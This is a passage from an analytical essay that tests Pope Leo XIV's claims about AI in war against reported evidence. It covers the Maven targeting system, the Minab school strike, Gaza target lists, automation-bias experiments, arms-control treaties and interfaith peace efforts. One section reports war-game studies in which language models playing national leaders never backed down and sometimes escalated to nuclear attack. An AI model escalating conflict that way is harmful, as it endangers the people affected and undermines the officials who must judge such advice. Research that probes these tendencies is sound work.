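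Reports of the system's speed also mix up different measures. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), the military said that AI tools helped it sift through vast amounts of data "in seconds". That is how long the computer takes, and an officer may spend much longer looking at the result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also describe an earlier American unit whose twenty people, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fewer people therefore look at each target, even if each looks carefully.

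It is less clear how many strikes depended on Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article from Foreign Policy In Focus, says almost all of the 13,500 strikes did. But the Reuters report it links to dates from 20 March, three weeks into the campaign, when the total was probably lower, so "almost all" needs better evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike. Critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

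### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's study of satellite images showed that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported.

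Accounts of what caused the school strike have changed. In March, sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error was probably responsible, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected the early speculation about AI. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg described in September an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

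Both accounts could be right. A program that draws on an out-of-date database repeats the database's mistakes, and an officer who trusts the program may not check further. The military also missed a note saying the building was a school, according to The Decoder.

In October the inquiry was still unpublished, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a person approved the Minab strike without finding out who was in the building. The strike would formally count as a human decision, but the officer lacked the understanding that human control requires. Neither the program nor anyone approving its advice seems to have identified the target as a school, so it would also be wrong to say that a machine decided to kill the children.

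### What has come out about Gaza

The best-known reports on target lists are by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. In November 2023 he described Gospel, a program that proposes buildings to attack, and in April 2024 he described Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and was wrong about one time in ten. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man.

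The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. It had been more open about Gospel, saying in 2023 that the system helped it produce targets quickly.

Later reporting focused more on commanders' orders than on the software. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early report that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. Also in December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike.

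That makes people responsible for the most important choices, but it doesn't establish how much judgment they used. A commander who accepts every name above a certain score has made one decision about thousands of people. The dispute is over whether an analyst then made a separate decision about each of them, and the army has not published the records that could resolve it.

### Drones in Ukraine and Sudan

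Jamming has pushed both armies in Ukraine towards drones that guide themselves to a target the pilot has marked. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

Drones that look for their own targets are much less well documented. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and published details of the drone's onboard computer. The hardware makes the claim plausible, but Ukraine has an interest in publicising such a weapon, and no public record seems to show how often the V2U has attacked a target that no pilot chose.

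Ukraine also uses programs such as Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield reports and recommend what to do. Kahn and colleagues group them with Maven as decision-support systems.

Drones have killed many civilians in Sudan, but there is no clear evidence that they used AI. In September 2025 a drone that witnesses and rescuers attributed to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, hit a mosque in El Fasher during prayers and killed more than 70 people. Nothing published seems to show that software chose the mosque, and a remotely piloted drone could have carried out the attack. Sudan therefore gives little support to Leo's sentence about machines, though it fits his complaint about weapons that let people attack without seeing a face.

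### Whether people check a machine's advice

A program's target list would matter less if officers reliably caught its mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias". The opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called "algorithm aversion".

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could change their answer after hearing an adviser's opinion. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

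People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. An army that gives officers only a short introduction to AI might therefore make some of them worse at checking it.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In the five easier rounds, people could see enough in the picture to catch bad advice.

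| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not take correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets did much better than the public, which suggests that training helps. But the 3.9% appears to be a share of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. The last row is a better guide to the danger. It shows that even people with military training accepted the AI's wrong answer about one time in twelve while looking at a picture that showed the right one.

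The 44.4% probably overstates the cadets' distrust of AI, because it seems to include those who were already right, heard the AI agree and had no reason to switch. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser 44% of the time, there would be about 519 AI-advised trials in all, almost exactly the number in the analysis.

The cadets were volunteers from one course, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Members of the public took the test three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI. More importantly, everyone in the experiment chose an answer before hearing the adviser, while in war an officer with a ranked list sees the machine's answer first. The test also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to look at a building because the software had not flagged it.

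Better software will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a program identify 500 targets correctly has less reason to check the next one.

Distrusting a machine can also get people killed. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Keeping a person in charge prevents some mistakes and causes others, so an army needs to know whether its officers more often trust a system when it is wrong or reject it when it is right.

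### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models as leaders rather than advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating.

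The study also found that conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. This is a problem for deterrence theory and is in line with Leo's doubts about it. But the players were language models, so the finding shouldn't be treated as evidence about governments.

Such games let researchers compare models under identical conditions and find bad tendencies before an army relies on the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the method to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The results can depend heavily on how the researchers word the situation, and a model may respond as if the crisis were a story in which the characters are supposed to fight. Companies have also released newer models since the February study.

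Language models' behaviour in war games must be compared with people's, because people escalate too. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and more than a hundred national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices but also differed significantly, and the models' behaviour varied from model to model.

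Even a perfect simulation would leave out the officials who receive a model's advice. In the Iran war, Claude answered officers' questions and helped them find points of interest, and nothing published suggests that it decided whether to escalate. The simulations are a good reason not to let a language model make that decision, but they do not show that any government has.

### Whether AI makes war easier to start

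Leo's prediction that AI will make governments more willing to fight is hard to test directly, because AI has only recently become important in war. Drones have a longer record, and they also let a government attack without risking its own soldiers.

Some of that record supports him. The number of American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from one in 2004 to more than 110 in 2010. Pakistan was officially an ally, and it is hard to imagine Washington sending pilots or troops across the border that often. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its attacks on Libya without approval from Congress, arguing that it did not need approval partly because American forces there faced little risk of casualties.

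Such campaigns can go almost unreported, which makes them hard for voters to restrain. American forces launched at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, with almost no coverage in the American media, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

But drones can also make a crisis less dangerous. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Trump would have found it much harder to hold back if a pilot had died. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players also responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

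Weapons without crews probably make small attacks more common and some retaliation less likely. This partly supports Leo, but the effect comes from the absence of a crew, not from AI, and remotely piloted drones have it too. AI itself may contribute by supplying targets faster than analysts could, which would help a government fight on a larger scale once it had decided to fight. The United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in the first 100 hours of the Iran war than the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months, according to an Airwars analysis cited in Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. No evidence has emerged that AI made either government more willing to begin the war.

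### Whether AI spares civilians

The opposite claim, which governments that resist a treaty often make, is that AI makes attacks more precise. There are sensible reasons to expect this. After Minab, some targeting experts hoped for an automatic comparison of each target with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag an anomaly for a person to review. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help armies to improve their record, as long as humans remain accountable. She was speaking to Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

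The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised targeting systems to find and nominate targets, not to limit civilian harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that these systems link several algorithms, so the flaws of one feed into the next. If five algorithms in a row were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right in 77% of cases.

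The monitoring group Airwars made the most direct attempt to measure the effect by comparing civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
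|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes and one third from more deaths per strike. AI may have contributed to either, but so may Trump's declaration earlier in 2017 that part of Somalia was an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules that protected civilians. Airwars cannot separate the two causes, but its figures count against a confident claim that the software made the campaign safer.

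During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and maimed a third, Barakat, according to Shabibi (2026) in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The military rejected Barakat's claim. A human decided to attack, but the attack probably would not have happened without the software.

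The Pentagon holds the best data and publishes little of it. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), and the military may not record its use of AI in individual strikes. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025. The Pentagon can still produce detailed accounts, as it did in a report required by Congress, where it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

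It has also lost many of the people who would do this work. In 2025, before the Iran war, the Trump administration ended a programme for limiting civilian harm (Allam 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The team responsible at Central Command, which runs that war, shrank from ten people to one (Zhang 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). If civilian deaths per strike rose in Iran, the cause could be these cuts, the software or both.

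A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI on similar targets, under the same rules of engagement and with the same number of staff. Independent investigators would count the dead in both groups, ideally without knowing which strikes used AI. They should also report total deaths, in case AI leads an army to strike more often.

If 20% of strikes without AI harmed civilians and AI lowered the share to 15%, such a test would usually detect the difference with about 900 strikes of each kind. The Iran war has had many times that number. But if Maven really supported almost all of them, there are hardly any strikes without it to compare, and researchers would have to compare strikes by how heavily officers relied on its advice.

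### How accurate the Pope's description is

Leo's sentence is accurate if entrusting a decision to a machine includes letting software choose which targets an officer considers. The United States did this in Iran on a scale that would have needed more people with older methods, and Israel has used software to produce targets faster in Gaza. "Increasingly" is also fair, since Maven began as a tool for analysing drone footage and now helps propose targets and weapons.

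The sentence is much less accurate if it describes weapons that choose whom to kill without human approval. Such weapons exist, and the V2U may be one, but public evidence does not show that they account for much of the killing in any current war. Most homing drones attack a target that a pilot has picked.

The evidence also points to human decisions that a statement about machines can obscure. People let the record on Minab go out of date and cut the staff who might have noticed. Others decided how many civilians a strike in Gaza could put at risk. Leo's World Day of Peace message, which blames political and military leaders for shirking responsibility, describes these cases better than his shorter November remark.

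## Whether agreements or changed attitudes restrain war better

In November Leo XIV said that political agreements and cuts in weapons cannot achieve integral disarmament alone, and he looked to education and religion for the rest. Holy See diplomats take a similar view of nuclear inspections. In a statement quoted in BusinessDay's *…As Pope Leo urges the Church to bear witness to truth*, they argued that verification is not enough unless states also address "the root causes of insecurity through dialogue and responsible engagement".

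The history of arms control offers a partial test. If the Pope is right, fear between states should tend to break down their treaties, whereas his critics' view implies that limits and inspections should hold even while the distrust lasts.

### Missiles in Europe

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to NATO. Crews blew up most of the missiles or cut them in half, and each side could send observers to watch the other do this. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

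The American and Soviet governments did not trust each other when the talks began. NATO was placing new missiles in Western Europe to offset Soviet ones, and negotiations kept faltering until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. His outlook made a great difference, which gives the Pope's view some support. But the change was in one government's leadership, not in a whole population, and the Americans still insisted on inspectors.

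The treaty's end is harder to interpret. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and short-range tests from a mobile launcher. In 2018 Dan Coats, the American intelligence chief, alleged that Russia had developed a forbidden weapon by running both kinds of test on the same missile. Russia denied breaking the treaty and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing Russia's alleged breach and China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit.

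Fear probably played a part, because Russia had objected since the mid-2000s that neighbours such as China could build missiles that it was barred from building. But ambition explains the episode at least as well. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, then ended that moratorium in August 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2025). By the end of October it had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times, a Ukrainian official told Reuters (*Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, The Star, 2025). Russia's use of the missile in an invasion it started shows that it was not arming only out of fear.

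The right to inspect had also expired in 2001, so no inspectors were in Russia when, by the American account, it developed the missile. Overall, the INF treaty's record supports the Pope's critics' case, because two enemies eliminated a whole class of their weapons under it and it stayed in force for 31 years.

### Nuclear limits during the war in Ukraine

New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, about 30% below the previous limit. It was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. Both countries met the limits on time in 2018, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026).

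Relations then deteriorated about as far as they could without open war. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges and said it would not resume them while Washington supported Ukraine. But it promised to keep to the limits. In January 2025, the US State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) also found no evidence of large breaches.

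The limits survived almost four years of the worst hostility since the Cold War, which is strong evidence against the claim that an arms race cannot stop unless attitudes change. Self-interest is the most likely reason, since neither country wanted to pay for a race that the other could match.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Washington wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to negotiate. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect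 the limits as long as the United States did.

Distrust ended inspections under the New START treaty, and worry about China made a successor harder to agree on. But losing a treaty also creates fear. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, points out that without exchanges of data each side has to plan for the worst case. An American general warned Congress in 2010 that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing". Leo's argument mostly describes how fear leads to weapons. New START suggests that governments can also reduce fear by agreeing to count weapons.

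Friendlier language between nuclear powers has achieved less so far. On 19 November 2026, a week before the Pope's speech, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their countries had said much the same in 2022, together with Britain and France. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the new declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), because no negotiations on nuclear cuts have begun.

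### Landmines and the fear of Russia

More than 160 states have joined the landmine treaty since 1997, promising never to use anti-personnel mines and to destroy their stocks. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, yet its members have destroyed over 55 million mines. It is relevant to AI weapons because a mine is a crude device that kills without anyone choosing the victim, and because a ban on software would also depend largely on states keeping their word.

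Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and gave the threat from Russia as their reason. Ukraine is still a member but has declared that it is suspending the treaty during the war, although the treaty has no procedure for that. The day before the Pope spoke, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Europe was planning to have anti-personnel mines again. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports the campaigners' alarm.

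The Pope has a good case here, because fear of a neighbour led the five states to abandon promises they had kept for years. Leo complained of "growing violations of hard-won treaties" in his World Day of Peace message, in a passage Czerny quoted. The five states did not violate the treaty, because it lets members leave, but if they lay mines, the effect on civilians could be similar to that of a violation.

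However, the case also raises a problem for the Pope's remedy of changing attitudes. Russia never joined the mine ban treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine, so its neighbours had good reason to be afraid. Peace education in Finnish schools would not have removed the danger. But fear of Russia did not by itself determine whether countries stayed in the treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, and its foreign minister argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for others to use mines.

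The withdrawals do not explain the recent rise in casualties, because the first ones took effect only in the last days of 2025. Mines and other abandoned explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the highest figure since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes 1,891 of the casualties to Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and 1,602 to Syria, where many people returned home after the Assad government fell. About 84% of the casualties were civilians. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a British demining charity.

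In *Scraps of Paper?*, Virginia Page Fortna (2003) studied ceasefires that followed wars between states after 1946. She found that peace lasted longer when agreements had stronger terms, such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle disputes, even after accounting for how destructive each war had been, how strong the two sides were and whether one had won outright. These terms do not require enemies to like each other. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a joint commission lets officers explain accidental fire. Fortna could not completely rule out that governments which accept strong terms are already readier for peace, but her results are evidence against treating agreements as secondary to changed attitudes.

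### Experiments on contact between groups

Leo believes that people who have really met strangers find war harder to imagine. His view resembles the "contact hypothesis", which the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. It holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when they meet as equals and work towards a common goal.

In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green looked for the most reliable tests of whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. They counted only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. Out of hundreds of studies, 27 qualified. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had the contact would be less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who did not about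 61% of the time.

Contact reduced prejudice about race or ethnicity substantially less than it reduced prejudice about, for example, disability. None of the studies tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, an age group that includes nearly everyone who decides on war.

Salma Mousa (2020), in *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, tested the effects of contact between religious groups in a setting much closer to the Pope's concerns. Islamic State had driven the Christians in her study from their homes. She organised two-month football leagues for 51 Christian amateur teams with 459 players. She randomly assigned some teams three extra Christian players and others three Muslim players.

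Christians on the mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christian players to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim from another team. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. They had learned to get on with Muslim footballers, which is valuable, but this did not extend to Muslims in general. They were not clearly more willing to use a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their general attitudes towards Muslims did not consistently improve.

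Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren's *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018) reports a similar pattern in Nigeria. The study covered 849 young men in Kaduna, a city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. Some took a 16-week computer course in mixed classes and others in classes of a single religion. Mixed classes did not reduce prejudice, but in games played for money, men from those classes discriminated less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes did. Much of the gap arose because men in the single-religion classes had become more discriminatory, so mixing may have prevented harm more than it created goodwill.

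### What peace education changes

Evaluations of peace education vary greatly in quality, and few follow participants for long. Four studies are among the more informative. *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools* (Sule Alan and colleagues, 2021) tests lessons in Turkey on seeing another person's point of view. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage, 2005) follows up a youth camp in Sri Lanka. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) examines a radio drama in Rwanda, and *Durability of Peace Education Effects in the Shadow of Conflict* (Yigal Rosen and Gavriel Salomon, 2011) examines school programmes in Israel.

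| Evaluation | Design | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan and colleagues, Turkey | 80 primary schools with Syrian refugee pupils, chosen at random to start the lessons early or later | Less violence between pupils, more friendships between Turks and Syrians | Measured at the end of the school year |
| Malhotra and Liyanage, Sri Lanka | A four-day camp for young people from rival ethnic groups, compared with similar people who did not attend; not random | More empathy, and larger donations to poor children of the other group | Still present after a year |
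| Paluck, Rwanda | Communities heard a year of radio drama about either reconciliation or health, at random | More open disagreement and more cooperation; little change in personal beliefs | Measured at the end of the year |
| Rosen and Salomon, Israel | Jewish and Palestinian teenagers in peace programmes, compared with others | Some attitudes softened, but core beliefs about the conflict did not | Faded within months without a follow-up |

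The Turkish study is the strongest support for Leo's interest in schools, because it was large and randomised and the children's behaviour changed. But those children had not grown up fighting each other. The Israeli programmes took place during an active conflict, and news from outside the classroom competed with the lessons. Leo is asking for peace education in both settings, but he should expect it to achieve less during active conflict, even though people need it most then.

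In the studies from Iraq, Nigeria and Rwanda, behaviour changed more than belief. Paluck's listeners changed their view of what their neighbours considered acceptable, but their own opinions hardly changed. A school or parish might therefore do more by making cooperation normal than by trying to remove resentment. Leo talks of transforming hearts and of respect becoming "an interior disposition", which puts the inner change first, but these studies suggest it may come later or not at all.

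None of these experiments measured whether people became less willing to support a war or a larger arsenal. A Christian who trains with Muslims might still vote for a government that buys autonomous drones.

There is some historical evidence that contact can influence policymakers. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Soviet and American scientists who had met for decades passed ideas on arms control to Gorbachev's advisers. In 1986, a private American group set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site with Moscow's permission. This showed that the Soviet Union could accept foreign monitors, a year before the INF treaty required them. The dialogue worked by helping to produce an agreement. It involved a few hundred specialists, whereas Leo told the Dicastery not to leave dialogue to specialists.

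### Mozambique, and church campaigns against weapons

The day after his inauguration in May 2025, Leo told leaders of other religions that if they agreed among themselves they could be "effective in saying 'no' to war" and to the arms race, Il Globo reported. The peace in Mozambique is the best example of this.

The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay association from Rome, had sent aid to Mozambique and knew people on both sides of its civil war. From July 1990 it hosted talks between the government and the rebel movement Renamo. The mediators were Andrea Riccardi and Matteo Zuppi (now a cardinal), both members of Sant'Egidio, along with a Mozambican archbishop and an Italian politician. The parties signed a peace agreement on 4 October 1992, ending a war in which fighting and famine had killed up to a million people.

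Sant'Egidio could offer Renamo respect and a neutral place to talk, which a foreign government might have found difficult. But it also helped that both sides had lost foreign backers as the Cold War and apartheid ended, that a severe drought had left soldiers hungry, and that donors paid for Renamo to become a political party. The agreement also had the kind of terms Fortna found useful. The United Nations sent thousands of peacekeepers and oversaw the demobilisation of more than 75,000 fighters.

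The peace in Mozambique brought partial disarmament. UN staff collected many guns but destroyed only a minority of them. From 1995, the country's Protestant churches gave people sewing machines, bicycles and farm tools in exchange for hidden weapons, and artists turned some of the guns into sculptures. Renamo kept some men under arms, fighting broke out again in 2013, and the two sides signed a new agreement in 2019. Sant'Egidio also brought Algerian opposition parties together in Rome in 1995, but the Algerian government rejected their peace plan.

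Religious groups have also campaigned for treaties. In Cambodia, the Jesuit Refugee Service worked with disabled former soldiers who called for a ban on mines. One of them, Tun Channareth, helped accept the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the international campaign against mines. The World Council of Churches and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International backed the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In the Netherlands, PAX, a peace group with church roots, helped gather over 40,000 signatures for a petition that led parliament to push the government to join the 2017 negotiations on that treaty. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it voted against the treaty.

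The landmine campaign led to the destruction of millions of weapons, though secular groups started it and religious groups were part of it. The nuclear campaign has not removed any warheads, because no nuclear power has joined the treaty. In both campaigns, religious groups achieved the most when they asked governments for a specific legal commitment. This pattern fits Leo's appeal to states on 30 October better than his November remark about the limits of agreements.

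### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Vatican's main project on AI with other religions is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a declaration that the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's food agency. Signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023. In July 2024 the academy and its partners held a two-day meeting in Hiroshima, where representatives of Buddhism, Hinduism and other religions signed.

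Holding the meeting in Hiroshima linked AI to the atomic bomb, and Francis asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in his message to the participants. The declaration they signed, the Rome Call, does not mention weapons and has no inspectors or penalties. Microsoft can honour it and still sell computing services to armed forces. The Rome Call shows that leaders of many religions can agree on general language about AI, but there is no sign that it has changed what any army buys.

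### What other religions have said about AI weapons

Leaders of other religions seem to have said little specifically about AI weapons in 2025 and 2026. The 2023 interfaith statement remains the clearest joint position. Soka Gakkai International, a large Buddhist organisation, supports a treaty as a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

More often, AI comes up in general terms. At Sant'Egidio's annual interfaith meeting in Rome in October 2025, Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, said that Muslim and Vatican teams were completing a charter on AI ethics he had begun with Francis. Leo XIV (2025), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*, told the religious leaders at the same meeting that they had gathered to proclaim reconciliation. The charter could have influence in many countries if it covered weapons, but it does not seem to have appeared.

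The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue has promoted peace at its own meetings, but not arms control specifically. In June 2026 it brought Buddhists, Hindus, Jains and Sikhs to Rome. The Holy See Press Office's *Communiqué of the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue* (2026) records the meeting's shared commitment to fraternity and peace but does not mention weapons or AI. In September Cardinal Koovakad asked an interreligious gathering in Buenos Aires to "educate for peace in our families and communities", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican cardinal calls on leaders of other religions to work together*. He listed religious freedom and care for creation among the participants' tasks, but not arms control.

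One reason may be that participants in interfaith meetings look for subjects on which everyone can agree. They can all endorse fraternity, but some, such as a Hindu from India or a Jew from Israel, may come from countries whose governments oppose a ban. Many religions also have no equivalent of a pope who can settle a position and send diplomats to argue for it. Most religions have yet to publicly take up the essential role that Leo says they have in disarming AI.

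### The objection that religion feeds wars

Religion can also make wars worse. In *Getting Religion?* (2007), Monica Duffy Toft found that religion was an issue in about a third of the civil wars between 1940 and 2000, and that these wars tended to last longer and kill more civilians than others. Religion may not have caused these wars, since leaders often turn to it once a conflict over land or power has begun. But religion can make compromise harder, because a fighter who thinks God gave him a city will not easily agree to share it.

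The war in Ukraine is a difficult example for the Pope. Patriarch Kirill, who heads the Russian Orthodox Church, said in 2022 that a soldier who dies doing his duty washes away his sins. In March 2024 a council that he leads called Russia's campaign a "holy war". Kirill had earlier engaged in dialogue with the Catholic Church. In 2016 he and Francis held the first meeting between a pope and a patriarch of Moscow, in Havana, and jointly appealed for peace in Ukraine.

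Leo answers in paragraph 223 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that such uses of God's name betray both God and religion. He repeated the point at the Assisi meeting in October 2026, saying that "War can never be waged in the name of God", as O'Connell reported. This gives believers a standard for criticising their own leaders, but it does not show that religion restrains war on balance.

A better test is whether clergy oppose a war their own country is fighting, and some do. In March 2022 nearly 300 Russian Orthodox priests and deacons signed an appeal for a ceasefire in Ukraine. That month a Russian court fined Ioann Burdin, a village priest, over an anti-war sermon. The patriarch continued to support the war.
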